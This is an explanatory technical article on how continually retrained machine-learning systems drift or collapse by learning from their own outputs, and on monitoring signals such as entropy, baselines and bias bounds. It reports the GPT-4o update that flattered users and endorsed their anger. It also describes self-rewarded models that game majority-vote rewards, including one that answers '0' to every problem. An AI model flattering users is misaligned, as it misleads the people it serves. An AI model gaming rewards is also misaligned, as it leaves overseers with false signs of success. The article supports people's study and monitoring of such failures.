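# Early Warning Signs of Self-Reinforcing Drift in Deployed Learning Systems

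## How a system drifts by learning from its own outputs

Self-reinforcing drift occurs when a machine-learning model trains on data that its own earlier outputs have shaped, so that its errors cause further errors. It occurs only in systems that keep learning after release. A classifier that nobody updates will give the same photograph the same label a year later. But many operators update their models with data from everyday use, and some of that data would be different or missing if the model had answered differently. In the late stage of drift, called collapse, the model stops producing some correct outputs altogether and may eventually give the same few answers to every input.

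### The loop and its forms

A model makes predictions, and the system or its users record those predictions, or something the predictions influenced, as data. The operator retrains the model on that data and deploys the new version, whose predictions start the next round. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) illustrates this loop with a model of house prices that learns from purchases it recommended. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an image tagger that labels some female doctors as nurses. Some users let the tagger label their new photographs and post them online. The developer later trains the next version on photographs gathered from the internet, including these, whose wrong tags look just like tags that people wrote.

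The tagger retrains on labels it made. Language models can likewise retrain on text they generated, and their performance on rare material then declines early, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Test-time adaptation is a tighter form of the loop, in which a classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it meets in use, guided only by its own predictions. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) formally defines collapse in this setting as the model's probability of predicting some set of categories going to zero although those categories still occur in the inputs. Its experiments take a model through the same series of conditions repeatedly, because a single pass may not reveal a gradual decline.

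Predictions can also shape the data without becoming part of it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that a lender's model learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. If the model wrongly rejects a group, it gets no repayment data from that group to correct the error.

Recommenders influence people's choices. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) simulates users whose interest in an item rises a little each time they accept it and falls a little each time they decline it. The recommendations narrowed to a small subset of the available items. Random noise in users' interests did not prevent this, but occasionally resetting those interests limited it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026)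 simulates periodically retrained recommenders on real shopping and music-listening data. With the level of use of recommendations held fixed, the same users' choices became less varied over time under every recommender tested. Heavier use could seem to make individuals' choices more varied when only final states were compared.

Assistants can learn from user reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor uses them to retrain its coding assistant and ships a new version as often as every five hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training reward. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, since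 users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was a single update rather than a long drift, but it shows how reactions to one version's outputs can influence the next version.

### What an observer can count

Someone monitoring a system of this kind can measure a lot without knowing any correct answers. One such measure is the output distribution, which is the share of each label, answer or action over many inputs. If a classifier marks 900 of 1,000 messages as ordinary, 80 as advertising and 20 as fraud, its output distribution is 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The tail consists of the rare outputs or cases, here the 2% marked as fraud.

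Two further measures use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when there are two equally likely outcomes.

Prediction entropy is the average uncertainty of individual predictions. A prediction split 50/50 between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit and one split 90/10 has 0.47 bits, so the prediction entropy over these two inputs is 0.73 bits. Marginal entropy is the entropy of the output distribution. It is 1 bit if a model gives each of two labels to half the inputs, and 0.08 bits if it gives one of them to 99% of inputs.

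Prediction entropy and marginal entropy are easy to confuse, but one can be high when the other is low. A good classifier that is 99% sure of every answer, and splits its answers evenly between A and B, has a prediction entropy of only 0.08 bits and a marginal entropy of 1 bit. A poor classifier that puts 60% on A for every input, and therefore always answers A, has a prediction entropy of 0.97 bits and a marginal entropy of zero.

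### A toy loop

Suppose a system sorts messages into two kinds, A and B, and nothing in a message reveals which kind it is. In truth 55% are A. A model that has learned this much gives A a probability of 0.55 every time and draws its answers in that proportion. Now the operator retrains it on its own predictions, and the training procedure sharpens them first, so that the likelier label gains. A share p becomes

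p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Each round squares the ratio of A to B, so a ratio of 1.22 becomes 1.49, then 2.2, 5.0, 25 and 615. The share of A rises slowly at first, from 0.55 to 0.60, and then to 0.69, 0.83, 0.96 and, after rounding, 1.00. Almost no B remains after these five rounds.

Some real training methods use squaring. *MixMatch* (2019), a method for learning from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, guesses the missing labels and sharpens the guesses before training on them. *Combining MixMatch and Active Learning for Better Accuracy with Fewer Labels* (2019) gives the sharpening setting used in practice, which for two labels is exactly the formula above. The same arithmetic applies to a model that generates its own training data at a low "temperature", a setting that favours likely answers. Truong and Truong (2025) derive in *Entropy Collapse* that sampling at temperature T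 raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so squaring corresponds to T = 1/2. In the extreme case, the model always chooses the most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto note that if a dataset has two nurses for every doctor and the pictures do not tell them apart, the most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse.

In a second run, half of each round's labels are fresh and correct. The new share is then the average of the sharpened share and 0.55. It climbs more slowly and settles near 0.69, which is 14 percentage points too high. At this value the correct labels exactly balance the sharpening, and a model that moves slightly away from it returns.

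| Round | Share of A, own labels only | Marginal entropy (bits) | Share of A, half fresh labels | Marginal entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The drift here comes from sharpening, not from the loop itself. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that a model which copies its training data exactly does not change when it is retrained without fresh data. If a fixed fraction of the data is fresh each round, the model converges to the truth. With half the labels fresh, the error halves each round, so a model at 0.69 would go to 0.62, then about 0.59, and on towards 0.55. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, which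 no real system has. It still counters the idea that every system trained on its own outputs must decay, and it gives operators reason to look for whatever in the pipeline favours the already likely answer.

With 1,000 messages a round, chance alone typically moves the measured share by about 1.6 points. The first run is 5 points away from its starting value after one round and 14 points away after two, so anyone who recorded the starting value should notice the drift quickly.

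Drift in the second run is harder to detect because its largest single step is about 2.5 points. A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one would find shrinking changes that look like noise, and would then report that the system had become steady. Comparison with the original record reveals the 14-point gap but cannot establish that it is an error, because a real rise in A messages to 69% would produce the same outputs. The fresh labels can settle the question, because 55% of them are A while the model answers A 69% of the time. An operator who trains on those labels without first comparing them with the model's answers will miss this evidence.

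### Harm, alarms and time

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) propose raising an alarm only when a model's error rises by more than an amount the operator sets in advance. If a model has a 5% error rate at release and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points, a shift that brings the error to 7% is benign, however different the new data looks, while one that brings it to 12% is harmful. In a system that keeps learning, the model may change as well as the incoming data.

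The false-alarm rate is how often an alarm fires when no harm is under way, and it is hard to interpret without a unit, such as per day or per year. A daily test that fires wrongly 1% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the days are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead limit the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on.

Detection delay is the time from the start of harm to the alarm, and lead time is the time from the alarm to the point when ordinary quality measures would have shown the failure. In the toy loop, suppose the operator accepts an error of up to 10 points in the share of A and sets an alarm to fire when marginal entropy falls below 0.8 bits. When the model trains only on its own labels, harm starts in round 2 and the alarm fires in round 3, a detection delay of one round. If the routine quality report would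 have revealed the failure in round 5, the lead time is two rounds. With half fresh labels, harm starts in round 5 and the alarm never fires, because the entropy never falls below 0.89 bits.

### Why accuracy tests can miss the drift

Continuing to measure accuracy, the obvious safeguard, would make matters worse in the toy loop because accuracy improves as the model drifts. A model that answers A with probability p is right with probability 0.55p + 0.45(1 − p), which is 50.5% at the start and 55% once B has disappeared.

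Something similar happens with real classifiers. Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures showed dogs, then ran 90 rounds of retraining as the dataset grew tenfold. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, it drifted mildly. The share it called dogs rose by 0.8 points, and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. A second experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the labelled people were women. The initial model predicted "female" 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds. When people supplied half the new labels, it still reached 95%.

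Test sets also become outdated, because an operator usually collects one before release and it reflects the inputs and concerns of that time. OpenAI evaluated its update before launch and tested it on a small number of users. Both sets of results looked good, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the good results.

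Testing a model on current cases requires knowing their true outcomes, which can take a long time to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical outcomes. A model retrained weekly could go through fifty rounds before the first outcome is known. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that fires when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% from its starting level. The alarm fired shortly after the decline began when outcomes were known instantly, but with delays realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

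Average accuracy can also hide drift. If fraud makes up 2% of messages and a model stops reporting it entirely, overall accuracy can fall by at most 2 points, and a slight gain on ordinary mail can offset even that. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) warn in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a recommender's accuracy on stored data can hold steady while results for a protected group get worse. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "silent collapse" for the general pattern, in which predictions lose variety while the usual validation scores stay level or improve.

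The people a model serves badly may also stop being counted in its average performance. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition that works less well for non-native speakers. Some of them give up on the product, so new recordings, and any test drawn from those recordings, come increasingly from native speakers.

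## Baselines and risk estimates before the system starts updating

In the toy loop with half fresh labels, only comparison with the original record revealed the full 14-point change. An operator has to make that record before the first self-update. It should contain a frozen copy of the model, a fixed probe set, the normal week-to-week variation of each signal, and a mark on every training item showing whether a person or the model produced its label. The operator should also estimate how strong the loop's feedback will be before that update.

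### What to record first

A frozen copy is useful only if it reproduces the original behaviour, so the operator has to save the model's weights along with the input-preparation code, decision thresholds, sampling settings and software versions, all of which affect the outputs. Retraining on the original data will not recover a lost copy, because training involves random choices and produces a slightly different model each time. A frozen copy can also help prevent drift. Where several models supply one another's training data, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* recommends keeping one human-trained model fixed to stabilise the labels. It also recommends keeping a permanent core of human data and mixing some of it into every round.

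The fixed probe set helps to separate changes in the model from changes in the world. Its inputs never change, so a lasting change in the live model's answers to them must come from the model or its software. A change in the frozen copy's outputs on incoming data must come from the data, because that copy stays constant. If a model samples its answers at random, the operator needs to run each probe input several times to learn how much the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

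The choice of probe inputs matters because models that perform alike on validation data from the training distribution can behave differently in tests that imitate deployment (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). A random sample also contains few rare cases. If fraud makes up 2% of messages, 500 random messages contain about ten frauds, and one extra miss lowers the measured detection rate by about 10 percentage points. With 200 frauds in the set, one extra miss lowers the rate by half a point.

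The operator must keep the probe set out of the training data and collect it before the loop starts. If a speech recogniser has already lost many of its non-native speakers, a probe set collected from its remaining users will include few of them.

Normal variation is easiest to measure while the model is constant. Suppose the message sorter runs for eight weeks without updates and marks 55, 52, 57, 54, 58, 53, 56 and 55% of messages as A. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 2 points. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points that chance alone produces with 1,000 messages, so the true mix probably varies a little too. With only eight weeks of data, the standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, and it is impossible to identify yearly patterns such as a Christmas rush.

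Once updates begin, the model's own changes affect the baseline figures. An operator who has a frozen copy of the original model and a store of old inputs can recompute part of the baseline later, but only from inputs that the updated model has not influenced.

Failing to mark which labels came from the model is the hardest gap to repair, because nobody can reliably identify those labels afterwards. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists what to store about training data, including the source, whether the data are real or synthetic, and the prompt and random seed behind synthetic items. It also calls for a record of all changes to the model. A self-updating system also needs a record of which model version supplied each label and whether a person merely accepted the model's suggestion, since that person might have chosen a different label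 without it.

Outputs that can return to the system through the internet need a mark that stays attached to them. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried that their model would train on its own output. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) warns that knowing where a generated item came from does not establish whether keeping it will improve a later model. But the marks do let the operator count human and model labels, which is enough for a first estimate of risk.

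### How far a bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto's estimate applies to any one bias the operator chooses to track, such as the share of pictures a classifier labels "dog". The calibration error is the gap between that share in the training data and in the trained model's labels for similar pictures. If 50% of the training pictures are labeled "dog" and the model labels 51% of similar pictures "dog", the error is 1 percentage point.

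Suppose each round adds m human labels and k model labels to the training data. However many rounds follow, the model's bias then stays within

(m + k)/m × calibration error.

If each update uses 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels, and training adds an error of 1 point, the model's total error levels off at 5 points. At that level, the model labels are 5 points too high and the human labels are right, so the new data are 4 points too high on average. Training adds 1 point, so the next model is again 5 points too high.

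The result depends heavily on correctly marking which labels are human. If half of the 1,000 labels marked as human were copies of the model's answers, the limit would be 10 points, and without any human labels there would be no limit.

The simple formula also leaves out time. When the operator keeps all old data, the original human labels dilute the model's labels for many rounds. The paper gives a longer formula that accounts for this. The table shows its results for a system that starts with 20,000 human labels, adds 5,000 labels a round and has a calibration error of 1 point.

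| Human labels among each 5,000 | Largest bias after 10 rounds (points) | After 50 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 50 |

After ten rounds, using 1,000 human labels a round instead of 100 makes a difference of only 0.3 points, although the eventual limits differ tenfold. Little drift in the first few months is therefore poor evidence that there are enough human labels. If the operator discards old data and trains only on the latest 5,000 labels, the same reasoning gives 4.6 points after ten rounds with 1,000 human labels each.

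The bound assumes that the kind of inputs stays the same, that fresh human labels follow the original distribution, and that the calibration error does not grow as the dataset grows. A real system can break these assumptions, and a recommender that changes what people look at breaks the first from the start. The theorem also requires a calibration error figure that covers every possible labelling of the inputs, but an operator can measure the error only on the initial model. That measurement is a lower bound on the required figure, so the calculated limit may be too low.

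In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the estimated bound on bias was usually cautious. The dog classifier's bias grew by 0.8 points and stayed well within the bound. When people supplied half the new labels, bias grew by only 0.3 points, and accuracy improved by 2.4 points instead of 1.6. When the researchers cut the training data back to its original size each round by taking a random subset, bias grew more and came closer to the bound. For the pictures of activities, the initial error of about 20 points soon pushed the bound past 100%, which made it useless as a numerical limit but still a fair warning of the drift towards "female".

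One text experiment exceeded the bound. The language model GPT-2 small completed sentences and retrained on data in which 80% of the new examples were its own completions. When it used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks, which the researchers counted as a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When the model sampled its text at random instead, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to beam search's preference for likely outputs, which leaves no guarantee on the calibration error. An operator therefore can't rely on the bound if the system always chooses the top answer.

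Researchers have since studied similar loops in many fields. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) lists work on bias from model-made labels in resource allocation, language processing and clinical trials. Much of the newer theory concerns what to do with old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes replacing the data each round, accumulating all of it, and training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated pool. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that a linear model's test error grows steadily if each round uses only newly generated data, and stays bounded if the operator keeps all the data. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, training on fixed-size samples can still lead to degradation. This is consistent with the larger growth seen with subsets in the dog experiment.

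Keeping all the old data slows the growth of a bias, but Hardt finds that it also slows recovery from one. Suppose a fifth of each round's new data is fresh and correct, and the model fits its data perfectly. If each round's data replace the last, an initial error shrinks by a fifth per round and halves in about three rounds. If old model output stays in the pool, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−1/5), so the total number of rounds must grow 32-fold to halve the error.

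After two self-updates, the operator can measure the strength of the feedback directly. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough, because in a simple loop each change is a constant multiple of the one before. Suppose the average prediction on the fixed probe set moves by 4 points in the first update and by 3 in the second. The ratio is 0.75, so the next changes should be about 2.3 and 1.7 points, and the total change should approach 16 points. The full method compares the changes input by input. It assumes that the model's influence is constant and that nothing else changes, so the estimate can be spoiled by a shift in the world between two updates, or by random training noise when the changes are small.

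### How many problems it takes to tip every answer

A model can also reinforce its own errors through rewards. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some of a model's answers, and training makes those answers more likely. When nobody has the correct answers, the model can answer each problem several times and receive a reward for every answer that agrees with the majority. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) examines why this training can end with the model giving the same answer to every problem, and derives a critical number of training problems above which this happens.

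In the basic model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and p is the probability that the model answers +. Confidence is the distance of ln(p/(1 − p)) from zero, so a confidence of 0.5 means a 62% chance of giving the preferred answer. If the model answers each problem three times, the average push towards + is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is zero at 50/50. It strengthens as the model prefers + more, peaks at 0.096 when confidence reaches 1.32 (a 79% chance of answering +), and then fades because there is little left to change. On a problem where the model prefers −, the push is equally strong in the other direction.

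The outcome now depends on which of two processes is faster. One is sharpening, in which the model becomes more certain of its preferred answer to each problem. With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training, so the model's confidence a on each problem grows at a rate proportional to F(a)/N.

The other process moves all problems together. Because the problems share the network's parameters, some parameter changes, such as a general preference for +, affect every answer in the same way. The coupling λ measures how strongly each problem responds to such a change. At first, half the problems lean each way, so their pushes on the shared preference cancel. Suppose chance then shifts every problem slightly towards +, by an amount w. Problems that lean towards + become a little more confident and the others a little less. If the push still strengthens with confidence, the problems that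 lean towards + now push harder than the others. The average imbalance is F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F, and it makes the shift grow at a rate proportional to λ²F′(a)w. This rate does not depend on N, because every problem's push contributes to the shared preference.

Dividing the shift's growth rate by the rate of sharpening removes time from the calculation. For each unit of confidence gained, the logarithm of the shift grows by

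λ²N × F′(a)/F(a).

Adding this up from the initial confidence to 1.32, where the growth ends, gives a total growth factor of e^(λ²NG), with G = ln(0.096/F(a)) and a now the initial confidence. Collapse follows if this factor can turn the accidental shift at the start, called the seed δ, into a shift of about 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G).

A larger training set is more dangerous in this model because each problem takes longer to settle, which gives the shared shift more time to grow.

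With an initial confidence of 0.5, a coupling of 0.2 and a seed of 0.01, F is 0.058 and G is 0.514. The critical number of problems is 4.61/(0.04 × 0.514), or about 224. With only 100 problems, the seed would grow about eightfold, to 0.08, before the growth stopped.

The formula is approximate, and Ding's simulations collapsed sooner than it predicts. Half the runs collapsed once λ²NG reached about 2.6, instead of the 4.61 used above. Using 2.6 lowers the estimate to about 127 problems, and in the simulations at a coupling of exactly 0.2, the threshold was near 100. The formula can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even when every assumption holds.

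The formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter. Halving the coupling roughly quadruples the critical number. In the simulations, a sixteenfold change in the number of problems per update changed the critical number only 2.2-fold. Models that started with a confidence above 1.32 never collapsed, however many problems they had. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also traces this kind of collapse to majority rewards combined with shared parameters. It calls the outcome inevitable, whereas in Ding's model collapse doesn't occur if the set of problems is small enough.

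Ding then tested the theory on a small neural network that judged which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. The experiments support the proposed cause. None of the 168 runs collapsed when the network's design ruled out a shared preference, but 335 of 336 runs collapsed when Ding added a strong one back.

Predicting collapse in advance went much less well. Ding measured the coupling and confidence of each initial network, simulated its training, and compared the forecast with the majority outcome in 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size. The forecasts were right in 71% of cases, slightly below the 73% that always predicting collapse would have achieved. In 43 of the 44 wrong forecasts, the network collapsed although the simulation had predicted stability. One network with a calculated G of zero, which should have been safe at any size, collapsed in 17 of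 42 runs.

The forecasts ranked the risks fairly well. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, they assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run 87% of the time. But much of this success came from identifying the networks without a shared preference. Among the ordinary networks, the forecasts were right in 67% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 81%. This is partly because the coupling can change during training. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. For now, the calculation can help an operator compare designs, but a low estimate does not justify less monitoring.

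### Trial runs to collapse

An operator can also provoke the failure offline and see how long it takes to appear. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with language models that learned from their own majority votes on mathematics problems.

In their runs, accuracy rose and then fell. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 17,000 problems without seeing the answers. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched and sometimes beat a model trained with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers tried five kinds of self-generated reward and many training settings, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

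In He and colleagues' experiments, a reward for the probability of the whole answer made answers shorter and shorter, while rewards for low entropy led to repetition. An operator who looked only at early results would have approved this training. With a longer trial, the operator can see when the gains end and which signals need a baseline, such as answer length and repetition.

The researchers measure the time to failure with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled answers that receive the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the correct answer. It approaches zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the majority vote then rewards every wrong sample.

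The formula that He and colleagues give for reward accuracy uses correct answers, although they write that their measure requires none. An operator who follows the formula therefore needs trial problems with known answers, even if the deployed system will learn without them.

The team tested seven models from the OLMo, LLaMA and Qwen families. Under settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, they lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps before collapsing. This number of steps is meant to predict how much a model gains from ordinary training with correct answers, and the models that lasted longer generally did gain more. The trials used 1.19 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

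The measure is promising for choosing between models, though seven is a small sample. The study did not test whether it predicts drift after deployment. The step counts also depend on the settings. Smaller batches made collapse happen sooner but left the order of the models mostly unchanged. An operator should compare models under identical settings and not use the number of steps to predict when the live system will collapse.

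Whether the model collapsed depended on the amount of training data. He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training remained stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In repeated runs with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Repetition does not explain the collapse, since the model saw each problem about 600 times in the smallest set, where training was stable, and fewer than 40 times in the set of 512.

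The safety of the small sets did not depend on the majority votes being right. In one test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on other problems still improved. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, whereas a large one shifts its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the output distribution of the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point, by a standard measure, as that of the model trained on 32.

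Ding developed the theory of the critical number to explain this contrast, so the contrast is not independent evidence for the theory. It also does not confirm the estimates of 127 and 224 problems above, which are close to the observed range only because of the values chosen for the example. Still, both studies suggest that an operator should run the trial with as many different problems as the live system will learn from. A pilot on 100 problems could look stable even if a deployed assistant, which receives new requests every day, would be unstable.

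The trial should also use the model the operator intends to deploy. Testing a smaller relative would take less compute, but in He and colleagues' comparisons the smaller models stayed stable for longer. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lasted considerably longer than the 4-billion-parameter one, and a 3-billion-parameter relative of LLaMA outlasted its 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

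## Watching prediction entropy

An operator can record prediction entropy with little extra computation and without knowing the correct answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls it the most predictive signal on a training dashboard. But training on a model's own outputs tends to lower prediction entropy whether or not those outputs are correct, and successful learning lowers it too, so an operator can conclude little from a falling curve without knowing what else changed.

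### Computing it

For a classifier, the operator applies the entropy formula,

H = −Σ p log p,

to each input's label probabilities and averages the results. The earlier examples used base-2 logarithms and bits, while most machine-learning code uses the natural logarithm and returns nats, which are worth 1.44 bits each. A dashboard that switches from bits to nats will show a 31% drop although the model is the same.

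A language model produces a probability distribution over the next token at every position in its answer. Verma's code computes the entropy at each position and averages over all positions in the batch. Long answers count for more in this average, so it can move simply because answers get longer. It can also dilute changes concentrated in a few positions. Verma compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the most uncertain 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change in token log-probabilities, and the most uncertain half accounted for 99.8%. The comparison covered only 2,048 tokens of mathematics, but it is a reason to plot the average over the most uncertain tenth of positions as well as the overall average.

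The other option is to measure uncertainty over final answers. The operator asks the same question several times, groups the attempts by their final answer and applies the formula to the shares. If 16 attempts give one answer 12 times, another 3 times and a third once, the entropy is 1.01 bits. The entropy measured from 16 attempts cannot exceed 4 bits, and small samples give estimates that are too low on average. With K possible answers and n attempts, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, or 0.09 bits here. The operator should therefore use the same number of attempts for each measurement.

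### Why training on confident outputs lowers it

Some systems lower prediction entropy on purpose. *Tent* (2020) introduced a form of test-time adaptation that minimises the entropy of a classifier's predictions. With two labels, let z be ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the model favours A and negative when it favours B. Each training step then changes z in proportion to

z × p(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 this pushes the model further towards A, and at p = 0.4 further towards B. The formula does not include the true label. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that with many labels, too, entropy minimisation raises the highest score whether or not it belongs to the correct label.

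The method can still improve accuracy for a while, because a reasonable classifier's favoured label is usually right. *Tent* presented its objective as needing none of the limits on updates that similar methods required, but later experiments contradict this. *RDumb* (2023) reproduces the failure with a linear classifier and two groups of points in a plane. The classifier reached good accuracy and kept it in one version, but in another, with added noise nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the groups, it reached good accuracy and then lost it, ending with low entropy and low accuracy. On real images, the adapted weights kept growing, but their growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size is a poor early signal.

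*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) traces the same rise and fall inside image classifiers. At first, adaptation moves the internal representations of new images close to those of the training images, and accuracy improves. Later the representations move away and accuracy declines. The paper uses this pattern to estimate accuracy without labels. It measures how much the predictions on a fixed set of images change during adaptation, and lowers the estimate as they change more. An operator with a fixed probe set can record the amount of change alongside entropy.

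Training on majority-vote rewards lowers entropy over final answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt agrees with it. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The average reward is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38. Training favours answers with above-average rewards, which here means only the most common one. One update that changes each probability p by p(p − 0.38) gives 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, and the entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.41 bits. It would fall by the same amount if the correct answer were the rarest of the three. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model answers "0" to every mathematics problem and earns the full reward because its attempts always agree.

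### Telling learning from collapse

A model that learns from correct answers also becomes more confident. If a spam filter's confidence and accuracy both rise from 80% to 98%, its prediction entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.14 bits because the filter has improved. Keeping entropy high doesn't guarantee better answers either. Hwang and Hwang added a reward for rare answers to majority-vote training on mathematics problems. The reward prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the model's attempts, but accuracy on a single attempt was lower than without it.

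Marginal entropy helps distinguish the cases. The table shows four models that choose between two labels, with all entropies in bits. It lists two versions of marginal entropy, one calculated from the model's answers when it always picks the likelier label, and one from its probabilities averaged over all inputs.

| Model's behaviour | Prediction entropy | Marginal entropy, answers given | Marginal entropy, averaged probabilities | Mutual information | Likely meaning |
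|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sure, A for half the inputs and B for the rest | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Healthy, if the answers are right |
| 99% sure of A for every input | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | Collapse |
| 60% sure, A for half the inputs and B for the rest | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | Weak model or unfamiliar inputs |
| 60% sure of A for every input | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | Model ignores its input but is not confident |

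The healthy model and the collapsed one have the same prediction entropy, so no threshold on it can distinguish them. Their marginal entropies, however, differ greatly.

The mutual information column is marginal entropy minus prediction entropy. It measures how much the answer depends on the input, and it is zero if the model gives every input the same probabilities. The subtraction works only if marginal entropy is computed from the averaged probabilities. Using the answers given would produce −0.97 bits in the last row, and mutual information cannot be negative. If the model samples its answers from its probabilities instead of picking the likelier one, the two versions of marginal entropy agree over many inputs.

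*RAGEN-2* (2026) uses the same quantities to describe the reasoning text of language models trained as agents. It uses the term "template collapse" for text that varies a lot between attempts at one problem but no longer depends on the problem. This corresponds to the last row of the table. Prediction entropy remains high, so an alarm triggered by a fall in entropy will not go off.

Mutual information can also miss failures. A model that swaps A and B on every input has the same 0.92 bits as the healthy one. In the toy loop, the model gave every message the same probabilities, so mutual information was zero from the start and could not fall, although both entropies dropped almost to zero. Plotting both entropies and their difference is safer than relying on the difference alone.

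### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed a language model through this kind of failure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem. For comparison, they trained the same model with correct answers, then tested both on competition problems outside the training data.

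On two of the three training sets, the self-rewarded model matched the peak accuracy of the model trained with correct answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, it improved at a similar rate at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated badly, while the other model kept improving. Longer training on one of the first two sets, beyond two passes through 12,000 problems, also ended in collapse. The runs by He and colleagues showed the same rise and fall.

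The reward, which here is the rate of agreement, jumped as test accuracy collapsed. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen the best figures of the whole run. The average divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of the original model also jumped at that point. An operator can compute this divergence by keeping a frozen copy of the original model. Both jumps closely coincided with the fall in accuracy, so they are more useful for confirming a collapse than for predicting one.

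The collapsed outputs also show why the choice of which entropy to record matters. Shafayat and colleagues found that these outputs consisted of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Per-token entropy was therefore very high, while entropy over final answers must have been close to zero. An alarm for low per-token entropy would have missed the collapse, whereas one for low answer entropy would have caught it but might also have fired earlier, while growing agreement still went with growing accuracy. The clearest sign was the same answer appearing for different problems, which lowers marginal entropy.

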